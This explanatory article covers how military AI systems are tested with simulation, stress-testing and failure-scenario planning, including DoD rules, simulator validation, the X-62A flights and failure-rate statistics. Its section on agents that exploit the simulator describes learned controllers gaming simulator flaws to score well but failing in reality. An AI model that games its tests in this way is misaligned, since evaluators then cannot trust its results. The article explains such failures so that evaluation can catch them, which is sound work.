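# Simulation, stress-testing and failure-scenario planning for evaluating AI in defence

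## What military AI tests have to show, and the three methods

Armed forces use simulation, stress-testing and failure-scenario planning to find out whether an AI-enabled system is safe enough to put into service. An AI-enabled system is a weapon, vehicle or software tool in which an AI component does part of the sensing, deciding or acting. Examples include a drone that recognises tanks and a program that ranks incoming threats for a headquarters. The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which now styles itself the Department of War, has the best-documented practice.

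The three methods are part of test and evaluation. Testing means collecting data on a system under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. "The camera detected 94% of ships" is test data. Evaluators can judge it only after someone has decided what percentage the mission needs, in what weather, and what the consequences of missing a ship would be.

### Developmental and operational testing

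Engineers run developmental tests to find and fix faults while they are still designing a system. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for this stage, also recommends passing the results to the people who plan how troops will use the system, because with AI the plan and the design tend to change together.

Operational testing puts the system in the hands of typical users, on realistic missions and against a realistic threat, to judge whether it is fit for service. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this work, and the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes its evaluations as independent. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), supports that independence by requiring testers to hold back a set of data that the developers never see. This set must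 not overlap with the data used to train, tune or check the model, and it must contain kinds of example that are new to the model. Otherwise, a high score might only show that the developers had fitted the model to the test data.

### An invented example: the patrol boat

A hypothetical uncrewed patrol boat steers itself through coastal traffic, classifies the vessels it meets, and refers doubtful ones to a human operator. It is unarmed and meets 100 vessels a day. Its safety requirement allows an unsafe close approach in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters.

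A boat that only just meets this requirement will make one unsafe approach every 100 days on average, and a fleet of ten such boats will make one about every ten days. The people who set the requirement have to judge whether that is tolerable, because a test can only show whether the boat meets the figure. Even that is hard to show. A boat has about 3,000 encounters in a month at sea. If encounters are independent of each other, a boat that makes an unsafe approach in 1 of 5,000 encounters, twice the rate allowed, would still have about a 55% chance of getting through that month without one.

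The requirement also doesn't say what kind of encounters the 10,000 should be. A calm afternoon in open water and a wet night outside a fishing port present very different problems. The figure therefore needs an operating envelope, which is the range of conditions in which the boat is meant to work, such as weather, traffic, jamming and type of mission.

### Why learned components strain the older methods

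In conventional software, a programmer writes the decision logic by hand. Suppose the boat's steering code had a rule to turn to starboard whenever another vessel came within a set distance ahead. A tester could read the rule, try one vessel just inside that distance and another just outside it, and have fairly good grounds for trusting the behaviour elsewhere. A learned component has no such rule to read, because its logic comes from patterns in the training data. The Department of Defense manual warns that such models often depend heavily on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate.

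Testers also have no full specification to test against. Nobody can write down everything that makes a shape on the water a fishing boat, which is why the designers turned to machine learning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the resulting problems, which include incomplete, subjective or untestable requirements and black-box components whose performance in untested scenarios is unknown. Training twice on the same data may also produce two different models, so a test result applies only to the particular model tested.

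Unfamiliar inputs are the next difficulty. A classifier trained on pictures taken in summer daylight may make mistakes in low winter sun, and may make them with high confidence. The patrol boat refers only doubtful vessels to the operator, so a confident mistake never reaches a human. On a crewed ship, the officer of the watch might catch it. The guidebook points out that taking the operator out of continuous control moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

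Developers retrain models often, and test evidence from one version only partly applies to the next. Even if the model stays the same, the evidence can become outdated because operating conditions keep changing, as when a new class of ferry enters service or an opponent repaints its boats. Testers call this data drift. It is one reason the Pentagon's manual requires operational testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue after the system enters service.

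### What each method can answer

An evaluator uses simulation to estimate how often the system fails. For the patrol boat, the evaluator builds a computer model of the boat, the sea and the traffic, draws a very large number of encounters from the operating envelope, and counts the unsafe approaches. A simulator can run through years of traffic without putting anybody at risk. If the model is faithful, which is far from certain, the count gives a better estimate of the failure rate than any affordable sea trial could.

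But a rate holds only for the mix of conditions used to calculate it. Suppose that 1% of the boat's encounters are with small unlit craft in fog, that it makes an unsafe approach in 1 of 100 of those, and that it never makes one otherwise. The overall rate is then exactly 1 in 10,000. The boat passes, but nobody should send it out in fog. In peacetime, its operators might keep it in harbour on foggy days. In a conflict, an opponent who discovers the weakness can wait for fog and send out small unlit craft, so these encounters may make up much more than 1% of the total and the overall rate would no longer hold.

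In stress-testing, the evaluator deliberately looks for conditions that make the system fail, using either an automated search or people playing the attacker. Many of these will be edge cases, which are rare or extreme conditions, or combinations of ordinary ones, at or beyond the limits of what the system handles reliably. The result is a list of conditions in which the system can be made to fail. Its length depends on the search as well as the system. Forty failures may mean that the system is terrible or that the search is very good, while an empty list shows only that one method, with one budget, found nothing. Neither result gives a failure rate, because the search looks for dangerous conditions rather than typical ones.

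Failure-scenario planning covers what happens after a failure and what people should do about it, which an evaluator can't learn from the failure rate and weak spots alone. A failure scenario describes a sequence from a cause, through the system's behaviour, to a harmful outcome. For example, an AI-steered boat meets a tug towing a barge on a long line. The boat's classifier identifies them as two separate vessels with high confidence, so the operator gets no alert. The boat steers between them and runs onto the tow line.

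Writing out the sequence shows where designers could interrupt it. They might train the classifier to recognise tows, require the boat to refer any close pair of vessels to the operator, or give it a better fallback. A fallback is what a system does when it can no longer be trusted to carry on, such as stopping, returning to base or handing control to a person. Often a simpler system monitors the AI and triggers the fallback, an arrangement known as runtime assurance. The obvious fallback is not always safe, because a boat that stops in a shipping lane becomes a hazard.

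Failure-scenario planning covers only the failures that planners can imagine, and a vivid scenario isn't necessarily a likely one. Evaluators therefore need to combine planning with the other two methods. They can simulate thousands of variations of the tow-line scenario to see how often it ends badly, and they can turn failures found in stress-testing into scenarios that no planner had thought of. They also need to stress-test the fallback that the planners design.

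The three methods are grouped this way for convenience. The 2025 Department of Defense guidebook sets out 29 methods and practices, including modelling and simulation, adversarial testing, automated outlier search and failure path testing, and evaluators do much of their stress-testing inside simulators. The three methods differ more in the question an evaluator is trying to answer than in the equipment used. Evaluators eventually combine the answers in an assurance case, also included in the guidebook, which is a structured argument that links claims about a system's safety to the evidence for them.

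### What US rules require

Two documents set most of the formal demands. The older is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic developmental and operational testing that gives "sufficient confidence" in a weapon system with autonomous functions. The system must work as expected in realistic environments against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. It must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or return to the operator for further input. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

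A programme could address the probability of failure with simulation and stress-testing alone, but to limit the consequences it must also work out beforehand what would follow a failure. The directive defines failure broadly to include human error, jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as malfunctions. Under this definition, a weapon diverted by a decoy has failed even if every part of it worked as its makers intended.

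The directive defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, which is weaker than the word suggests. It gives no figure for "acceptable", though it assigns a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. In practice, a number like the patrol boat's 1 in 10,000 therefore has to come from the programme's own requirements.

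When a system is updated after its first round of operational testing, testers must check that the update has not degraded critical safety features, using simulation and other automated tools wherever feasible. A new operating state requires additional tests tailored to it, and a change in how the system moves between states may require the whole system to go through operational testing again.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so none of this applies to the patrol boat as described. If the boat carried a gun, the testing rules would apply even if an operator selected every target. In most cases, senior officials would also have to approve the boat if it could select and engage targets by itself.

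The Department of Defense manual covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems generally, so it does apply to the unarmed boat. It also sets more practical requirements. Test strategies must include simulation for conditions too rare or dangerous to test otherwise. Testers must connect the real system to virtual simulation, in which real people use simulated equipment, and constructive simulation, in which the people are simulated too, to explore its failure states safely. Tests of how well a system survives attack must include attacks on the AI itself, such as data poisoning, which corrupts the data behind the model, and evasion, which feeds it inputs designed to deceive. Evaluators must assess the consequences of potential errors and support arrangements for monitoring a fielded system, such as the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. All three methods have a basis in these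 requirements, though not under those names.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and generative AI, which includes large language models, until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers the patrol boat's classifier if it learned from labelled pictures, but not the steering if it learned by trial and error in a simulator, even though the steering is the component most likely to cause a collision.

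The manual seems unchanged so far in 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the December 2024 edition in July 2026, with no changes recorded. The directive is less settled. It was issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to issue a new update within 90 days and to review the directive every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego asking how the Pentagon would guard against harm to Americans and allies from such a quick rewrite. The deadline fell in early September. News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention a reissued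 directive, which is weak evidence that none exists, so the 2023 text is the safest guide for now.

Much of the argument over the revision is about definitions, which determine which systems must go through the tests. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. CSIS would go further and treat the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as itself a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, a targeting program with no vehicle or munition attached would have to meet the directive's requirements for testing in realistic conditions and against adaptive adversaries.

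## Building a simulation and checking it against reality

An evaluator who wants a failure rate for the patrol boat has to start with a question narrow enough for a simulator to answer, such as "In coastal traffic, by day and night, in winds up to force 5, in what fraction of encounters does the boat pass within 50 metres of another vessel?" Unlike "Is the boat safe?", this question fixes the conditions, the measurement and the form of the answer. (The boat, the 50 metres and the wind limit are invented.) The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), which covers the models and simulations behind the department's decisions, uses the term "specific intended use" for this kind of statement. The statement sets out the class of problem, how the user will apply the model, and what sort of output the model will produce. The level of detail the simulator needs and the way it is later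 checked both depend on this statement.

### Assembling the model

The evaluator then needs models of the boat, its sensors, the sea and the other vessels. The boat model calculates how quickly the hull turns or slows after a command. The sensor model produces what the camera and radar would pick up, including spray on the lens and glare off the water. Traffic is probably the hardest to model, because other skippers react to the boat. Some may speed up to get past an uncrewed vessel when they see it hesitate, and others may slow down for a look.

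If the operating envelope includes an opponent, the simulation has to model the opponent too. The Department of Defense instruction makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. That seems sensible, since a programme office that modelled the opponent itself would have an interest in making it weak.

The Department of Defense guidebook of 2025 recommends running the real system's exact software in the simulator wherever practical, rather than a model of it. A simplified model of the boat's steering would behave as its designers think the steering behaves, so it would not reveal the mistaken assumptions the evaluator is looking for. The obstacle is often legal, because developers may own the software or interface documents that testers need. The guidebook suggests negotiating access in the contract. It also recommends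 government-owned simulators, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals.

The next choice is fidelity, meaning how accurately the simulation captures the system and its surroundings. Higher fidelity is not always better, because a detailed model takes longer to run and has more parameters to measure. A model that treats other vessels as moving points on a flat sea may be enough to test the boat's choice of route, but it is useless for testing the classifier, which needs realistic pictures of hulls in the rain. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, argue for combining evidence from several levels of fidelity. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers already work at different levels but have trouble pooling their results.

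A controller trained in a crude simulator can work on a real robot. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a soft, single-motor robotic fish. In their simulator, the force of the water depends only on the fish's velocity at that instant, so the fish leaves no wake. A full fluid simulation would have been too slow for the millions of attempts that training required. The controller then steered the real fish in an outdoor pool without any adjustment and came within 5 centimetres of 11 out of 22 stationary targets. In the simulator, it had to reach more than 95% of targets before moving on to each harder stage of training. The two figures come from different sets of targets, so the drop is only a rough measure of the gap between simulation and reality. Even so, a transfer considered successful in this literature can miss half its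 targets, which is a good result for a fish with one motor but would be far too poor for a patrol boat.

### Constructive, virtual and live runs

A constructive run of the patrol boat involves no real people, so the evaluator can run thousands of encounters overnight. A virtual run puts a real operator at the console, so the evaluator can test whether the operator still checks the thirtieth doubtful vessel of a watch properly. A live run uses the real boat at sea.

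Many useful tests mix live, virtual and constructive elements. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers put the boat's actual computer on a bench, feed it artificial camera and radar signals, and return its steering commands to the simulator. This can expose faults that wouldn't appear if the software ran on an office machine, such as a processor that overheats and sends its commands late. (The Department of Defense guidebook uses the abbreviation HITL for human-in-the-loop testing, which is different.) Testers can also take the real boat into empty water and add simulated ships to its sensor feed, so that steering into one doesn't cause a real collision. The guidebook recommends starting with mostly constructive tests and adding virtual and live elements as the system matures.

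One advantage of constructive runs is that they can be faster than real time. If an encounter lasts ten minutes, one computer would take nearly two years to run 100,000 encounters in real time. A simulator that runs 100 times faster would finish them in about a week.

But the AI may not be able to keep up. Suppose the boat's steering software issues a command every 100 milliseconds and takes 80 milliseconds to compute it. A fast simulator could calculate the next 100 milliseconds of sea and traffic in one millisecond, but it would then have to wait 80 more for the command. The whole run could go at only about 1.2 times real time.

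Running the simulation faster than real time can change the AI's behaviour. Some planning software keeps improving its answer until time runs out. With a tenth of the time it will choose worse routes, and on a much faster computer it may choose better routes than it could at sea. Either way, the test no longer shows how the boat would behave at sea. The guidebook warns that faster-than-real-time runs of such software may lose realism and value. The evaluator can instead run 100 copies side by side in real time. That also takes about a week but needs 100 times the computing hardware, and if the software runs only on the boat's own type of processor, the evaluator will have to buy 100 of those.

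### Verification, validation and accreditation

The simulator has to pass checks before anyone relies on its results. The Department of Defense instruction divides these checks into verification, validation and accreditation.

Verification checks that the simulator matches its developer's description and specifications. If the specification makes waves steeper in shallow water, verification checks that the code does too. Validation establishes how accurately the simulator represents the real world for its intended use, so it requires measurements of real waves. A simulator can pass verification and fail validation if its programmers correctly implemented a bad specification. Accreditation is the official certification that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose. It is a decision about risk, and a named organisation must take responsibility for it.

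The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) adds tougher rules for simulations whose results stand in for live data in operational testing. The operational test agency, not the developer, decides on accreditation. It must set the acceptance criteria at the beginning, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate, because otherwise it could be strongly tempted, after years of work, to accept whatever error the simulator has. For major programmes that DOT&E oversees, accreditation must also come before the runs whose results will be used in the evaluation, unless DOT&E grants a waiver.

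The manual bars validating a simulator with data that its developers used to create, fit or train it, just as AI models are tested on held-back data. If the developers adjusted the simulated hull to match last summer's sea trials, they need new trials to validate the simulator.

A simulator validated for one use is not automatically valid for another. An error of five metres hardly matters when the boat usually passes other vessels at 200 metres, but it would ruin a test of how the boat comes alongside a pier. Similarly, a simulator's agreement with daytime trials in light winds does not show that it is accurate at night in a gale. Under the manual, a simulator cannot be accredited until validation has covered the part of the envelope that testers intend to explore.

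Live data are not always available there. Testers may then compare the simulator with a more detailed one, ask experts to review it, or use physical laws to extend live results into untested conditions. They must report the limitations, and in some cases the lack of live data rules out accreditation altogether. (Some aspects of war have no reference data at all, a problem that a later section takes up.)

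### Comparing simulated and live results

Checking a simulator only by comparing averages can be badly misleading. In one invented example, the boat's closest distance to other vessels averages 200 metres both in simulation and in sea trials under the same conditions, but the standard deviation is 40 metres in simulation and 50 metres at sea. Comparing only the averages would miss this difference in spread.

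Unsafe approaches, though, are those inside 50 metres, far below the average distance. If the distances follow a bell curve, 50 metres is 3.75 standard deviations below the average in simulation, and the boat gets that close about once in 11,300 encounters. At sea it is only 3 standard deviations below, and the boat gets that close about once in 740. The boat therefore meets its 1-in-10,000 requirement in the simulator but misses it at sea by a factor of more than 13. Real distances are unlikely to follow a bell curve exactly, especially at the extremes, so a careful evaluator would compare the full distributions and focus on the close passes.

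Detecting a difference in spread also takes more trials than one might expect. After 30 sea trials with a measured standard deviation of 50 metres, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 40 to 67 metres, which still includes the simulator's 40. After 100 trials, the interval narrows to roughly 44 to 58 metres, which clearly excludes it. The Department of Defense simulation manual requires testers to work out beforehand how much data they need. They can do this with a power analysis, for example, which calculates the smallest sample likely to reveal a difference of a given size.

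Pooled results can hide errors that cancel out. If the simulated boat passes 20 metres too wide in rough water and 20 metres too close in calm water, the average passing distance will be right if half the runs are in each. The manual therefore calls for live and simulated tests under matching conditions, spread over as much of the operating envelope as possible.

It also separates random uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, from systematic error, which does not. If the simulated rudder is slightly too responsive, a million runs will make the result very precise but will not correct the error.

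### Where the reality gap comes from

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, draw a useful distinction. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments. The performance gap is the difference in how well a given control system does in them:

performance gap = |J(simulation) − J(reality)|

Here J is the system's expected score, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. An evaluator also needs to know the direction, because a simulator that underrates the boat will waste money, while one that overrates it may get somebody killed.

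The performance gap depends on both the simulator and the AI, so retraining the boat's steering can change it even if the simulator stays the same. A simulator therefore does not have to be perfect because, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out, a system can transfer well if it is robust to the remaining differences between simulation and reality.

They trace the reality gap to dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. Dynamics covers how things move. Simulators treat flexible parts as rigid, use inaccurate values for mass or friction, and advance time in steps, which accumulates small errors. They often replace irregular disturbances with simple random noise, although each real gust or wave is related to the one before it. They rarely model batteries, so a simulated motor keeps its full power when a real one would be losing it. Simulated people usually follow set patterns with a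 few basic reactions, which is a serious weakness when testing a boat that must respond to how other people steer.

Simulators tend to make perception and actuation easier than they are in reality, which makes the AI look better than it is. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) notes that simulated observations are usually too complete, often giving the AI the true state of the world, and that most simulators assume actions take effect at once. A simulated patrol boat might know every ship's exact position and turn its rudder instantly, while a real one has to work from blurred radar returns and wait for a hydraulic pump to move the rudder.

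### Agents that exploit the simulator

These errors become more dangerous when an AI learns inside the simulator. Reinforcement learning favours actions that score well, including those that do so only because the simulator is wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) call this "simulator exploitation" in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*.

In the robotic fish simulation, for example, thrust depends on the square of the tail's speed, which is proportional to the width of the stroke multiplied by its frequency. A stroke one-tenth as wide and ten times as frequent therefore produces the same thrust. When Maloney and colleagues let the controller command the motor directly, it settled on a tiny, rapid flutter that nobody had validated. Limiting the motor's speed did not help, because the controller made the strokes smaller and more frequent. They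 then ruled out the flutter by capping the frequency at the highest value they had measured on the real fish. They expected the flutter to fail in real water, but this was a prediction rather than a test result.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports a starker case, in which the simulators were neural networks trained on recordings of a four-legged robot. They predicted held-out recordings accurately, and control policies trained inside them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, or about one. Outside the learned simulators, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.

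The training data explain much of this. They had 10,000 rows and no falls, so the simulators could not learn what falling looks like. The failed policies also reached situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than a policy from the simulator's original developers did.

The audit shows that checking a simulator against fresh data can miss errors if the data contains no failures. New recordings of flawless walking would have made these simulators look accurate, and the policies would still have fallen over. A patrol boat simulator built from careful voyages has the same weakness if none of those voyages included a near-collision. Its builders need some live data from close encounters, which they could collect safely with a remote-controlled target boat.

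Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against an adversary that looks for policies whose results the simulator predicts badly. In their experiments, this cut prediction error in the regions that matter most to a policy by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. A simpler precaution is to train the AI in one simulator and evaluate it in another built by different people. If the boat has learned to rely on an over-responsive rudder, it will still score well in the simulator where it was trained. The second simulator may have the same fault, so this precaution reduces but does not remove the need for live trials.

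### The X-62A: from simulated dogfights to live flight

The best-known military attempt to cross the gap between simulation and reality began with a tournament of simulated dogfights. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the last of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built around open-source flight software. It was constructive and ran faster than real time, which suited agents that learned by trial and error. In the final event, the winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, 5–0.

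The agent won mostly with very accurate head-on gun attacks, and it had what DeMay and colleagues call "perfect state information", an unrealistic advantage for that kind of shooting. According to The Washington Times (2024), no one had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The simulator was good enough for the trials' purpose, which was to find out whether AI could be taught close-range air combat, but the 5–0 score is much weaker evidence of what would happen in the air.

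DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme took up that problem. It originally planned to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. It skipped the drones, which its manager said saved a year or more, and went straight to the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The first ACE flights took place in December 2022, with a safety pilot aboard and simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager as reporting no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", and gives no figures for the differences. The Aviationist (2026) counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, shared between ACE and an Air Force Research Laboratory programme on longer-range combat.

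ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). In 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test of AI in close-range combat. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory disclosed who won.

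That is good evidence that AI trained in simulation can fly a real fighter under supervision, but weaker evidence about any particular agent. Kohler also reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so an evaluator could hardly treat them as 21 tests of the same system.

A later project, Have Remy, tested the move from simulation to flight more directly. During 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, engineers trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomised conditions, a technique known as domain randomisation, in the hope that real conditions would fall within the range the agents had already met. The best agents moved up through medium- and high-fidelity simulators, and at least five reached the final stage of about half a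 dozen live flights that autumn, in which a real aircraft flew against a simulated missile.

The agents mostly flew as expected. Once, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down in order to turn left, which left the crew floating out of their seats. The manoeuvre was not necessarily a mistake, since the project did not judge the agents on whether they escaped every missile. But a simulation that scores only evasion does not penalise a manoeuvre for its effect on the people on board.

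Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points. A test point is a single planned manoeuvre or condition, so one flight can include many. A comparison of predicted and flown paths would be more informative than the company's own description of the transfer as "robust". The company also recreated the agents' in-flight behaviour in its simulator, which let engineers test corrections within hours. This is a sensible way to improve a simulator, but under the Pentagon's manual, engineers can't validate the simulator with the same flight data they used to refit it.

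Even a perfect match on these flights would have left a lot untested. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A did not then use real-world sensors or face contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. Tests with real sensors have since begun. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights, using target data from an infrared sensor on the X-62A. The announcement does not give the number of attempts or compare the results with simulation, so it shows that the system can intercept a live aircraft but not how closely its performance matches the simulation.

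Testing on the X-62A is also slow and expensive. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* argues that it is prohibitively so for an effort as large as the US Air Force's, which has plans for more than 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. Simulators will probably have to supply most of the evidence for those jets, which makes the lack of published gap measurements more worrying.

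### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 fighter is flown by a human pilot, not AI, but its testing shows how long it can take to build an adequate simulator. Its operational testing required 64 trials against dense, modern air defences that outdoor ranges could not reproduce. The Pentagon planned to run them in the Joint Simulation Environment, a facility in Maryland where real pilots fly simulated F-35s. Formal operational testing began in December 2018, and the Pentagon had hoped to decide on full-rate production by the end of 2019. But the simulator still had to be completed and validated, and pilots did not finish the 64 trials until September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, after it had already bought hundreds of the aircraft.

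A delay that long would be awkward for an AI-enabled system, whose developers may retrain it several times a year. Evaluators might not have to revalidate the simulator each time, because the sea and the hull stay the same when the patrol boat gets new steering software. But new software may steer the boat into situations that the old software never reached, as the fish's controller did with its flutter. After each retraining, evaluators should check whether the boat still operates in the conditions where they compared the simulator with live data. If it doesn't, they need new sea trials before they can rely on the simulated results.

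## Estimating how often a system fails from simulated runs

With an accredited simulator, an evaluator can run the patrol boat through ordinary encounters and count the unsafe approaches. The count will often be zero if the boat rarely fails, but a boat that fails too often can also score zero by luck.

### What a clean record shows

If a boat fails at a rate p and its encounters are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is very close to 3/n. A boat with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting through all n without a failure, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate when no failures occur. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is common in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for side effects that never appeared in a trial of more than 30 people.

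The patrol boat needs about 30,000 encounters without an unsafe approach to show that it meets its limit of one per 10,000 encounters. At 100 encounters a day, that would take 300 days at sea. A simulator that runs ten-minute encounters at 100 times real speed would take about two days. Three days of live trials, with 300 encounters and no failures, would show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which is 100 times the limit.

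Boats that are safe enough often fail this test. A boat that makes an unsafe approach in 1 of 20,000 encounters is twice as safe as required, but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without an unsafe approach. After one failure, the evaluator needs about 47,000 encounters in total to support the same claim, and after two, about 63,000. The evaluator should set the number of runs and the pass mark before testing starts. A boat exactly on the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a developer who repeats the test 14 times with fresh random weather has about an even chance of at least one pass.

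The evaluator also needs to check that the runs are independent. Suppose the simulator generates one day's weather and then runs 100 encounters in it. After 30,000 encounters, the evaluator has seen only 300 days of weather, and if the boat's failures come mainly from rare weather, the bound of 1 in 10,000 is far too optimistic.

Estimating the failure rate takes many more runs than bounding it. To know the rate to within about 20%, an evaluator needs roughly 100 failures. A boat whose failure rate is at the limit would need a million encounters to produce that many, which would take the simulator about ten weeks. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) explains that the number of runs grows in inverse proportion to the failure probability, so a system that fails a tenth as often takes ten times as long to measure.

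### Importance sampling

Most of those million encounters would be uneventful passes in good visibility. Importance sampling spends more of the runs on dangerous conditions and then corrects for having done so. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes the attention it has attracted in autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance. The estimate is

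failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum over all n runs of f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

x stands for the conditions in a run, and f(x) is 1 if the boat fails and 0 if it doesn't. The conditions occur with frequency p(x) in real service and q(x) in the simulated runs. If the evaluator simulates a condition 500 times as often as the boat would meet it in service, each failure under that condition counts as 1/500 of a failure.

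Suppose weather and shipping records show that fog with dense traffic makes up 1 in 1,000 of the boat's encounters. The evaluator makes it half of 10,000 runs. The boat makes 250 unsafe approaches in the 5,000 foggy runs, a rate of 5%, and none in the 5,000 ordinary runs. The estimate for real service is therefore

0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 0% = 5 in 100,000

This is half the rate allowed. If the evaluator had drawn 10,000 runs in their natural proportions, they would have expected about ten encounters in fog with dense traffic and, more likely than not, no failures. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate in those conditions, based on the 5,000 foggy runs, is about 4.4% to 5.6%. Ordinary sampling would need more than five million runs to measure the contribution of those conditions to the overall failure rate as precisely.

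### Why the patrol boat has not yet passed

The evidence is weakest for ordinary encounters, where zero failures in 5,000 runs only puts an upper bound of about 6 in 10,000 on the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this calculation, the rule of three, also works for subgroups, such as patients of different ages and sexes. Because ordinary encounters make up 99.9% of real service, the upper bound on the boat's overall failure rate is also at least 6 in 10,000, six times the requirement. The best estimate of the boat's failure rate meets the requirement, but the evidence is also consistent with a rate well above it.

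The estimate is fragile. Each ordinary run stands for about twice its share of real encounters, so one unsafe approach among the 5,000 ordinary runs would have raised the overall estimate from 0.5 to 2.5 in 10,000. If the system really failed in 1 in 10,000 ordinary encounters, the evaluator would still have had about a 61% chance of seeing no failure in those runs.

More ordinary runs would settle whether the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Fog may contribute up to 0.56 in 10,000, which leaves 0.44 in 10,000 for everything else. To show that the rate from other causes is below that, the evaluator would need about 68,000 ordinary runs without a failure, which is practical in a simulator. The simple test needed only 30,000, but here the bound for fog takes up over half of the allowed rate. The combined confidence is a little under 95%, since either bound could be wrong. An evaluator who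 stops at the 10,000 runs and reports "5 in 100,000" without the bound makes the system look safer than the runs have shown it to be.

The other weakness is the 5% failure rate, which came from simulated fog. If the simulator's radar returns are too clean and the boat would really fail in 15% of these encounters, the overall rate is 0.001 × 15%, or 1.5 in 10,000, and a pass becomes a fail. The interval of 4.4% to 5.6% doesn't account for this systematic error. An error in the weather records can have the same effect. If fog with dense traffic makes up 3 in 1,000 encounters instead of 1, the overall rate is again 1.5 in 10,000.

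Validation in these conditions is therefore more useful than extra simulated runs. The 300 live encounters would probably include no fog with dense traffic, since the boat meets it about once every ten days. But testers could stage 100 such encounters with remote-controlled target boats. They would see about 5 unsafe approaches if the true rate were 5% and about 15 if it were 15%, so they could usually tell the two rates apart.

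### Choosing what to oversample

Importance sampling can be worse than ordinary sampling if the evaluator oversamples the wrong conditions. Suppose the evaluator had put 9,900 of the 10,000 runs in fog and 100 in ordinary conditions. Each ordinary run would stand for about 100 real encounters, and a single failure there would raise the overall estimated failure rate to about 1 in 100.

Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, describe the theoretical ideal, which is to simulate only the conditions that cause failure, each in proportion to its real frequency. One run would then give the exact failure rate, but the evaluator would already have to know that rate to calculate the weights. Practical methods approach this ideal step by step, using the failures found so far to decide where to sample next. *A Survey of Algorithms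 for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that these methods need enough failures to learn from. A method that concentrates too early on the first weak spot can also miss another one. Renganathan and Booth guard against this by always drawing some runs from the natural mix of conditions.

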